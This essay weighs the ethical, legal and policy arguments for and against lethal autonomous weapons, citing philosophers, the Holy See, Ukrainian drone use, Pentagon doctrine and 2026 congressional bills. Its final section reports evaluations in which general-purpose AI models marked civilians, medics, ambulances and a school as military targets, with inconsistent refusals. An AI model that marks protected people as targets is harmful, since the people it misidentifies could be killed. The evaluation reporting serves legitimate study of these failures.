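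The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, wants a binding agreement and a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons (Vatican News, 2024). Its representative repeated the call for a moratorium in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). A moratorium is weaker than a permanent ban because states can end it, but it would halt development while it lasted. In his first encyclical, published in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that people must keep responsible control of lethal force and may not hand the decision over to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

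### A duty not to delegate killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave that idea a careful defence in a 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may kill a person arbitrarily, even in war.
2. A killing escapes being arbitrary only if someone has weighed the reasons for it in the particular case and judged them sufficient.
3. Only human beings can make that judgment.
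4. Therefore people and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start lethal force without a human decision in each case.

Asaro compared this with a criminal trial. A defendant has an interest in the right verdict, but also a right to a hearing before people who consider the evidence. Replacing juries with a program that reached the right verdict more often would still deprive defendants of that hearing.

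One objection is that mines and artillery shells do not deliberate either. Defenders of a ban can answer for the shell fairly easily, since a person chose where it would land a minute or so beforehand, but mines are harder to distinguish. Campaigners can point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but states did so mainly because these mines kill and maim civilians long after a war, and they kept anti-vehicle mines, which do not deliberate either. The precedent supports a ban on weapons that people cannot direct or contain. It gives much less support to the claim that killing without deliberation is wrong in itself.

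A commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank that enters a valley during the next hour has also made a decision. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues in *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) that this is not enough, because no one, "at the moment a life is taken, holds that death in conscience". That is true of the drone, but it is also true of a cruise missile that hits a barracks two hours after launch, or of a battery that shells a hill at night without knowing who is there. Taken strictly, Asaro's second premise would therefore rule out much of ordinary warfare.

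The argument is more persuasive if delegation is treated as a matter of degree. If the drone hunts for ten minutes in one valley, the commander can have a fair idea of whom it will kill and why. If it hunts for a week across a province, the order to launch has almost nothing to do with any particular death. On this reading, the duty not to delegate supports tight limits on time and area, and a complete ban only on weapons that no such limits could make acceptable.

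The third premise faces a newer doubt because a current language model can write out the reasons for and against a strike, whereas a target classifier of 2012 could only report a match. A distinction made by Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, addresses this doubt. According to The Catholic Herald (2025), he holds that a machine can make a "choice", while a "decision" is a human act that involves weighing values such as dignity. People who think that weighing values consists of the right kind of calculation will not accept this. Campaigners can still point out that a model has nothing at stake in the outcome and cannot answer for it. This is close to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly bear responsibility for a fully autonomous weapon's crimes.

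### Dignity and the data point

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a different objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wanted states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules, and he thought that if such killing is inherently wrong, no technical skill could justify it. He and later writers on dignity reason along these lines:

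1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. Respecting it requires the killer to recognise the target as a human being, and to be able to hold fire for that reason.
3. A machine registers only that its sensor readings fit a profile.
4. Therefore a machine that kills a person violates that person's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

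Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand the value of a life because they are not alive. Stop Killer Robots (2025) uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and then using that data against them.

The second premise depends on the chance that a soldier will show mercy, which is real but unreliable. In his memoir of the First World War, *Goodbye to All That*, Robert Graves recalled watching through a rifle sight as a German soldier took a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who by Graves's account hit him. A machine that matched the man to a target profile would not have felt that reluctance. But Graves's reluctance did not save the man, and an engineer could program a machine never to fire on anyone undressed.

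Critics also say that victims may care more about surviving than about who decides. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers would kill ten civilians in a series of raids and machines would kill six. It is hard to justify the four additional deaths by appealing to the victims' dignity. Defenders can reply that some rules hold even when breaking them would save lives, as the ban on torture does, but the comparison helps only partly. Torture does something terrible to its victim whatever its effect on the number of deaths, while it is difficult to say what further harm a person suffers by being shot by a machine rather than a sniper.

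In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that the dignity objection applies only to autonomous weapons. He argued that it makes little difference to people under attack whether a pilot or a machine selected them, and that both can make them live in fear. American drone crews have killed unidentified men because their movements fitted a suspicious pattern. People made those decisions, but they still treated the men as data. If the wrong is treating people as data, the objection also applies to decision-support software, which the campaigners' treaty would largely leave alone.

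In 2006 Germany's constitutional court applied the idea of dignity to killing by a state when it struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order pilots to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be using the innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. They saw no violation of dignity if only the attackers were on board, because the state would then be responding to what those people had chosen to do. The case did not involve autonomous weapons, and the ruling depended on whom the state would kill and why. By that reasoning, an autonomous weapon accurate enough to attack only soldiers who are fighting might respect dignity, and a minister who orders the killing of innocent people might violate it even after long reflection.

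Unlike the delegation argument, the dignity argument gives campaigners a reason to treat people differently from vehicles. But it is not clearly a stronger objection to killing by machine than to many human ways of killing.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for the wrong in the killer's reasons, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagined a racist who longs to kill members of another ethnic group and joins the army when his country enters a just war against them. He shoots only lawful targets, so his record looks the same as a good soldier's. Most people would still think something was wrong with his killings and would rather the army sent someone else. Their argument can be put in three steps:

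1. A person who kills in war ought to do it for reasons that justify the killing, such as stopping an attack.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all.
3. Therefore a killing by a machine lacks something that it ought to have, even when it is lawful and accurate.

The example of the racist soldier may prove less than it seems to. He is alarming partly because he might shoot a prisoner tomorrow, which a reliable machine would not do. A machine is also indifferent rather than hateful, so a soldier who feels nothing is a closer comparison. And someone can argue that the relevant reasons belong to the commander who launches the weapon, just as nobody asks whether a bullet has good motives. Purves and his co-authors have to insist that the machine makes its own choice after it is launched and before it kills, which is more plausible for a drone roaming a city than for one that flies at a single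 column of tanks.

They also claimed only that such killings are morally deficient in at least one respect, which other considerations can outweigh. Their argument is a reason to post soldiers at a checkpoint if machines would do equally well, but it doesn't settle how many lives the right motives are worth if machines would spare hundreds of civilians. Anyone who wants a ban without exceptions needs Asaro's duty or Heyns's claim of inherent wrong, which are stronger and harder to defend.

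In the same paper they argued that a robot could not replicate moral judgment because no list of rules can capture it. This argument is somewhat weaker now that engineers train models on examples instead of writing out rules, though imitating good judgments may still not be the same as making them.

### The people inside the tank

A drone that destroys a tank usually kills its crew. If it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, it is equally wrong whether the person is on foot or in a tank. Yet the two-tier proposal would ban a machine from killing the person on foot and might allow it to kill the crew.

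Campaigners can partly answer this because the "data point" objection does not apply directly to the drone, whose sensors look for the shape of a vehicle and never reduce anyone's body to a profile. But Asaro's objection still applies, because nobody judged that particular crew's case, and so does the objection about reasons. To be consistent, campaigners who rely on those two arguments should also want to ban anti-tank drones.

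A practical reason for the distinction is stronger. A tank is a military target by its nature and remains one until someone destroys or abandons it, while a person may be a civilian, or may surrender a second before the shot. But this reason is about error and the law of war, so it would weaken if machines became good at recognising surrender.

### When accuracy makes things worse

Some arguments for a ban get stronger as the weapons improve. Jones warned that small armed drones could pick out people by age, gender, ethnicity or political leaning, and that a small group could launch them in huge numbers. An inaccurate drone would be nearly useless for targeting people this way. The institute therefore regards cheap autonomous weapons as a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

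Owuamanam worries about the people these weapons will be used against. An army that risks no soldiers loses one of its reasons to avoid war, and the people it attacks may have no way to fight back. He compares this with the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that European forces used against African armies armed with spears. He adds that the number of countries with armed drones has grown from fewer than ten in 2010 to more than forty, and that over 65 armed groups now have drones of some kind.

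These are good reasons to control the weapons, but they do not show that killing by machine is wrong in itself. Remotely piloted drones, for example, also spare the attacker any risk. Owuamanam mixes the two kinds of argument when he compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says states banned because nobody could predict or contain whom it killed. That reason would not apply to an autonomous weapon with predictable effects, but he would still want to ban it if it targeted people.

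### Casualties or dignity?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, German political scientists who favour regulation, think campaigners have relied too heavily on the danger to civilians. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), they pointed out that whether machines can tell civilians from soldiers depends on the state of technology. If engineers solve that problem, the main argument for a ban no longer holds. It may even become an argument for the weapons, since anyone who opposed them only because they killed too many civilians ought to welcome one that killed fewer. The objection based on dignity would still hold if sensors improved, and it applies to soldiers as well as civilians.

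Human Rights Watch now objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of both capability and dignity. It says that they might misread a threat "at least at this point" and doubts that they could ever read people as well as people do. It adds that the objection from dignity would remain even if they could. Including the second objection is prudent, because AI has repeatedly done things that experts thought it could not.

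Relying on dignity also has drawbacks. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost their legs, but no one can photograph an offence against dignity. Philosophers disagree about what dignity requires, and a defence ministry can say that it respects dignity by using the most accurate weapon it has. Rosert and Sauer also argued, in a 2021 comparison of disarmament campaigns, that the methods that worked against mines and blinding lasers transfer poorly to autonomous weapons. Mines and blinding lasers are particular devices, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. This gives campaigners a reason to focus less on naming a forbidden object and more on demanding human control over the use of force, as they have increasingly done.

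### What the public thinks

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because the Geneva Conventions refer to the "dictates of public conscience" as a source of protection. In December 2018, Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries for the campaign. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 61% of respondents opposed using weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and 22% supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents agreed that machines should not be allowed to kill.

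Americans' answers in recent polls depend heavily on the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March 2026. In it, 73% said American policy should definitely or probably "require a human operator to approve the use of lethal force" when an AI-powered weapon is about to kill, and 12% said it should not. Fox News asked voters during the fifth week of the Iran war who should make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 93% chose a human over an AI system acting alone. In the same poll, about four in ten felt comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Neither question about human control mentioned missile defence, where a ship's crew could die if a person had to approve every shot.

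Support for a ban on development is much weaker. In September 2025, Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup survey in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. When the question supposed that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% supported developing them.

Unease about AI in general explains some of the concern about autonomous weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a poll from 25 February 2026 in which 54% of adults were "very concerned" about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement". Similar shares were very concerned about AI spreading misinformation (56%) and monitoring people online (54%).

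The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. In every country they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", but only in Britain was the system's average rating, 3.89, below the midpoint of four.

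Jungherr and colleagues also asked people about principles, such as whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly with these principles rated the autonomous system lower (standardised coefficient −0.17), but their agreement had almost no connection with their support for the six uses overall. Their rating of the autonomous system was about four times as strongly associated with how beneficial they thought AI was for society. The question described a defensive weapon attacking "enemy units", so opposition to a machine that hunts people is probably stronger than these results suggest.

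## The case for allowing autonomous weapons under human judgment

Most opponents of a ban agree that a commander should be responsible for what a weapon does. They disagree with campaigners about whether a person must choose each target, and some think machines will eventually avoid killing civilians whom soldiers would have killed.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the humanitarian case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), beginning with how soldiers behave. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting someone or unnecessarily damaging property. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as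 likely to mistreat civilians.

Arkin thinks a robot could avoid many of these failures. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't stop, because waiting could get him killed. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can order it to hold fire until someone in the car shoots. It can't want revenge for a dead friend, and it could combine readings from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin also expects it to avoid the mistake, common in people under stress, of fitting new information to what they already believe. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They thought a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing.

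Arkin also designed an "ethical governor" to keep a robot within the law. When the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire. It compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions, such as firing into a cemetery, and with the robot's orders, since the robot may use lethal force only if its mission requires it. If the proposal passes, the governor estimates the civilian harm from each available weapon and firing position. It then picks the least harmful combination that would still work, or blocks the attack if every option would do too much harm relative to the target's importance. Another component, which Arkin modelled on guilt, takes weapons away from the robot after an attack causes more damage than the robot predicted.

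His team tested the governor in a simulation based on a 2006 event in Afghanistan, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held their fire because the men were in a cemetery. The simulated robot also held its fire, but the simulation had labeled the place as a cemetery, which a robot in a real war would have to work out. The governor can apply a rule about hospitals only if something has correctly identified the hospital, and the simulation didn't test whether machines can do that reliably.

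Arkin called the idea that robots could behave better than soldiers a hypothesis. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until the weapons met that standard, and he wanted robots to work beside soldiers on narrow tasks such as countering snipers, without replacing them. He thinks robots need to do better than people do now, not be perfect, and that if they did, the humanitarian argument would favour using them.

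### Existing law and gradual norms

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban partly because they expected weapons to become autonomous in small steps. For example, an armed robot guarding a base might at first report movement and wait for a guard to approve each shot. When attackers get faster, the army might let the robot fire unless the guard objects. After a few upgrades, the guard might have about a second to object, hardly enough time to look at the screen. The army would never have decided to build an autonomous weapon, and it would be hard to say which upgrade a treaty should have forbidden.

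Anderson and Waxman also thought that a ban would mainly restrain the states that meant to obey it, and that if more discriminating weapons could save lives, a ban would prevent them from doing so. They preferred to apply the existing rules of distinction and proportionality. They proposed that the United States set standards for designing and testing these weapons, explain them publicly, agree on them with allies, and tighten them with experience. Over time, other states might accept those standards as normal, and eventually as law.

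This resembles Collingridge's advice to take small steps that people can correct. It suits a jammer or a missile interceptor, whose early mistakes will probably be misses, but is much less suitable for a gun that shoots at people, because the experience that improves the standards would include wrongful deaths. Gradual norms also depend on openness, since other states can't copy or criticise a practice they can't see. The Pentagon has disclosed almost nothing about which weapons have gone through its senior review, so Anderson and Waxman's own government has not followed their plan on this point.

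### Jamming, speed, swarms and too few soldiers

Armed forces have more practical reasons to want autonomy. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. An enemy can jam the link, and hills or buildings often block it when the drone flies low. Troops put jammers beside the things they want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres before the target, when the pilot needs it most.

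Software that finishes the attack is one answer to jamming, and optical fibre is another. Since 2024 both armies in Ukraine have flown many drones that unroll a fibre behind them, which keeps a pilot in control however strong the jamming is. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, and it is no use to an aircraft that has to fly hundreds of kilometres.

Speed is the oldest reason to allow autonomous weapons, and it is why the Phalanx gun exists. Swarms make the problem worse because there are more targets. Suppose 60 drones reach a base within two minutes, and a guard needs ten seconds to check each one and approve a shot. One guard can handle 12 drones, so the base needs five guards who never hesitate or pick the same drone twice. The commander could instead make one decision, to shoot down every drone that crosses the fence in the next two minutes. That is still a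 human decision, and probably a better one than 60 hurried approvals.

The swarm example concerns defence against machines, which the ICRC's two-tier proposal would mostly allow. The shortage of soldiers is an argument for broader autonomy. One pilot normally flies one attack drone at a time, so a country that is short of people can't fly more drones just by building more. It needs drones that require less attention from pilots, and those that require the least would find targets, including people, by themselves.

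### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on these questions. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. But people steer most of those drones all the way to their targets.

When a drone has guidance for the last stretch of its flight, the pilot flies it towards a vehicle and marks the vehicle on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre, so the drone keeps flying at the vehicle even if the pilot's video cuts out. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their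 targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that pilots would need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine.

These estimates don't come from controlled trials, and jammers and drones have both changed since. Still, a gain of that size would explain why Ukraine wants the software. The hit rate measures how often drones reach the target their pilot marked, not whether that target was lawful. The pilot still chooses the target, so these drones mostly fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, and their results are good evidence for letting software steer but very little evidence about letting it choose targets.

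There are fewer cases in which software did more. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had been used on a small scale to attack without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service sent 117 drones against Russian air bases, and it reported that some lost their signal and used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. Neither account included an error rate that outsiders could check.

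In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Bondar says that drones needing little or no human help still fall short of their promise, and she describes AI guidance as part of a continuing contest over radio links. The military need is therefore real, but the best-documented solution so far is modest and leaves the choice of target to a person.

### Judgment without approving each attack

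American policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not control of it by hand. A commander who studies a valley before sending a drone to hunt tanks there for an hour can therefore meet the standard at launch.

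The Pentagon has several reasons not to require a person to approve every shot. Such a rule would disable the Phalanx when a ship most needs it. American officials have also argued in Geneva that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting, and that an operator who approves by reflex every strike the software recommends exercises hardly any judgment. A commander with an hour to study the valley may well understand the attack better than an operator with five seconds.

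That last argument is a strong one, but it holds only if the situation doesn't change after the commander's decision. If refugees enter the valley 20 minutes after the launch, an operator watching the video could see them, but the commander's earlier judgment would be useless. The directive nevertheless kept its wording in the 2023 revision, which Horowitz called "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The wording has lasted through very different administrations and technologies, perhaps because it leaves "appropriate" undefined and so commits nobody to much.

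### The Pentagon's direction in 2026

According to Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote in his strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, applies the same priority to choosing targets. It foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, and a new chapter on the future contrasts such systems with current practice, which it calls "human in the loop". According to NDTV, the doctrine also says that the speed of war and the progress of America's rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It still holds commanders responsible for the effects of an attack, whatever tools they use.

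When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine in June, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply doesn't contradict the doctrine, because it describes the present and the chapter is about the future. The part about targets covers only AI. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects and shoots at missiles using radar rules that predate modern AI, so the reply can be accurate while American weapons already choose some targets. The reply also doesn't commit the department to keeping its current practice.

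On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, that would spread drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to fight persistently "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

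The command's name makes it sound more radical than it is, since most of the drones it would buy could have pilots. The command may also start with fewer powers than Hegseth wants. The president can create it and then notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and National Law Review notes that the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. According to the memorandum, the defence secretary is expected to delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The army's acting secretary already ordered it on 1 October to speed up work on autonomous "fires", the military's word for artillery and missiles, and to field them by the 2028 fiscal year. That could mean driverless launchers whose crews still pick the targets, or something closer to the tank-hunting drone.

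### The Senate committee's middle position

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would allow autonomous weapons and write conditions for them into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but for the first time listed what a weapon would need in order to meet it:

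- human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and must receive enough data to do so;
- they must have a way to intervene or end the attack, and a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and the logic behind its choice of targets.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

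Much of the wording came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Other Democrats wanted stricter rules, as MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes, while the House asked for less. The proposals differ widely on the drone that hunts tanks in a valley for an hour.

| Proposal | Main requirement | The tank-hunting drone |
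|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin's bill | A human must authorise any lethal strike by an autonomous system | Probably illegal, unless the launch order counts as authorisation |
| Adam Schiff's bill | A named commander keeps ultimate authority; reviews and records | Legal after review |
| Senate committee's bill | Supervision, a means to stop the weapon, records, incident database | Legal if someone can watch and stop it |
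| House bill | The Pentagon updates its policy within a year and identifies the people responsible | Legal if the updated policy allows it |

The Senate's conditions conflict with one of the best military reasons for autonomy. An army facing jammers wants drones that work without a radio link, but nobody can supervise a drone once its link has failed. The Pentagon might argue that a timer disabling the drone after an hour counts as a way to end the attack. If lawyers accepted that, the condition would limit how long a mistake could last, but no one could stop the drone if refugees entered the valley.

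The records and the database may matter more than they seem to, because outsiders have almost no figures on how often these systems fail. Without them, neither Arkin's hypothesis nor its critics' claims can be tested against experience. The weak point is the office of the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The committee would have it confirm that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Senate text doesn't mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether officials could still skip the review.

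None of this is law yet. The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents among its provisions. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version over the war with Iran and the overall level of spending. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and had not announced an agreed version by early December. The incident database probably has the best chance, since both chambers have drafted something like it. The Senate's plan to authorise a robotics command much like Hegseth's looks less likely to pass, because the chairman of the House committee has signalled difficulties, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones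 For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Congress has little time to pass the bill, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January and any unfinished bill lapses then. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably get through. It is much harder to predict whether that version will include the conditions on autonomous weapons.

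### Whether humane machines would mean fewer deaths

The claim that autonomous weapons would be more humane than soldiers is still a forecast. Nobody has published evidence from a real war that a weapon choosing its own human targets harmed fewer civilians than soldiers would have in the same place. Sensors and classifiers have improved enormously since Arkin wrote, so the forecast may come true. But it was always easier to build a weapon that feels no anger than one that can tell civilians from combatants. Landmines feel no anger, and they kill children because they can't detect who stepped on them.

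Arkin's argument about self-preservation also depends on commanders being willing to lose a robot that waits to be shot at before it fires. Commanders are more willing to lose cheap drones, but these carry cheap cameras, and commanders will want to protect an expensive robot with excellent sensors.

Much of the restraint Arkin hopes for doesn't require autonomy. Engineers could fit his governor, which acts as a brake, to a weapon that a soldier fires. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a similar weapon that recognises protected signs such as the red cross and breaks off its attack. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, NDTV reports. Such a check might have caught the Iranian school that American records labelled as a military site. The software could prevent a killing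 that a person ordered, but it couldn't start one. A fair test would compare the autonomous weapon with a soldier who has this help, not with the angry and exhausted soldiers in the 2006 survey.

The other objection would apply even if the forecast came true, because the qualities that could make the robot humane also make force easier to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers kill ten civilians in 100 raids and machines would kill only five. If commanders then order 300 raids because no soldier is at risk, 15 civilians die. Machines that kill half as many civilians per raid save civilian lives only if commanders order fewer than twice as many raids. The Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to make unmanned weapons cheap and plentiful, so commanders would very likely use them more.

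Anderson and Waxman answered an early form of the objection that keeping soldiers out of danger makes politicians readier to go to war. They argued that it would apply equally to body armour, and that keeping soldiers in danger to make politicians hesitate uses those soldiers as a means of political pressure. This is a strong reply on behalf of the soldiers, but a weaker one for civilians in the country under attack, who gain nothing from the soldiers' safety and may face more strikes because of it.

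Cheaper force isn't always bad. Ukraine is defending itself against a larger invader, and most people who support it are glad that a drone costing a few hundred dollars can stop a tank. The same drone would also lower the cost of a war of choice, and testing its accuracy can't show which kind of war it will make more common.

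## Can machines apply the laws of war?

The law of war binds the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, not the machine, so how much the machine has to judge depends on where the commander sends it. Sometimes the weapon would have to make fine judgements during the attack, as Arkin hoped his ethical governor would. At other times a commander can send a fairly crude weapon to a place where it will find almost only lawful targets.

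### Tanks, fighters and people who have stopped fighting

A tank is about the easiest target to judge because civilians rarely drive one, so a classifier that recognises its shape has mostly established that it is a lawful target. An autonomous weapon might still fire at a wrecked tank or a surrendering crew, but soldiers make those mistakes too.

A fighter without a uniform has no distinctive shape for a machine to recognize, and even a rifle proves little where farmers and night watchmen carry rifles. A man digging beside a road at dusk may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and a camera records the same movements either way. To decide whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting, lawyers usually ask whether his digging is likely to harm one side, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help the other side. The answers depend on what he intends and what happens next.

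Wounded soldiers wear the same uniform as healthy ones. The law protects them only while they do nothing hostile, and from above a man lying still in a trench could be dying or taking aim. Surrender is much harder to recognize when a soldier improvises than when he raises a white cloth. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to the camera of a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. A pilot watching the video understood him, and the crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which he did to Ukrainian lines. A program could have spared him only if its designers had foreseen something like his gestures or programmed it to hold fire in uncertain cases.

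The 1977 Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. Engineers have to pick a threshold, and in a crowded place even an accurate detector has the same problem that the parcel classifier had with rare military vehicles. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 people are fighters, and a detector finds 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It flags 95 fighters and 198 civilians, so about two thirds of the people it flags are civilians.

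The result depends mostly on who else is there. The table uses the same invented detector in three places.

| Place | Fighters | Other people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Non-fighters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Village that most residents have left | 100 | 900 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| Trench line with five medics | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

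The trench figure makes the detector look more accurate than it is. Medics look far more like soldiers than shopkeepers do, so a detector that wrongly flags 2% of shopkeepers might flag most of the medics.

Engineers could adjust the detector until only one civilian in a thousand set it off. It would then flag about ten civilians in the town, but it would also miss more fighters. If it still found 60, one flagged person in seven would be a civilian. Requiring an independent second check to confirm each flag would help more. If that check had the original detector's error rates, about four civilians and 90 fighters would remain flagged. But fighters will change their habits once they learn what the detector reacts to, while civilians, who don't know, will go on setting it off.

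Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that machine learning works by statistical inference, so some error always remains. That alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, because soldiers also act on probabilities and the law requires feasible care, not certainty. The size of the error and whom it harms also matter.

### What chatbots marked as targets

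*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports a test of how general-purpose models label people and buildings. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in the scene, then showed models pictures from simulated attack and observation drones and asked them to mark targets.

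Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. According to NDTV, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around medical staff, and around 14 civilians in a single scene. The law of war expressly protects medics and ambulances, so those boxes are clear errors of distinction if anyone reads them as a target list.

In another test, Vals AI used real satellite pictures of Minab, a town in southern Iran where American missiles had struck a primary school next to a military compound in February. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the pictures dated from 2024 and 2025, years after a wall was built between the school and the compound. The researchers asked each model to mark military targets, and counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

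NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%, and that OpenAI's three models never did. When the researchers described the task differently, the Opus count rose only to 23, but the OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times. Their earlier zeros therefore depended on how the task was described. Even a model that made this mistake once in every 11 attempts would have about a 5% chance of making none in 32. All 32 attempts concerned one school, so the test can't give an error rate for schools in general.

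Refusals were unreliable, and models also change quickly. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. These percentages include correct marks on the compound next door, so they measure how often models mark something, not how often they mark the wrong thing.

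Vals AI tested commercial chatbots, which are too slow and need too much computing power to aim a small drone in flight, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. The tests did not measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military workflows. A classifier trained on thousands of pictures of military vehicles might do far better, or fail in other ways. The results are evidence against asking a general-purpose model what to bomb, but weak evidence about purpose-built weapons.

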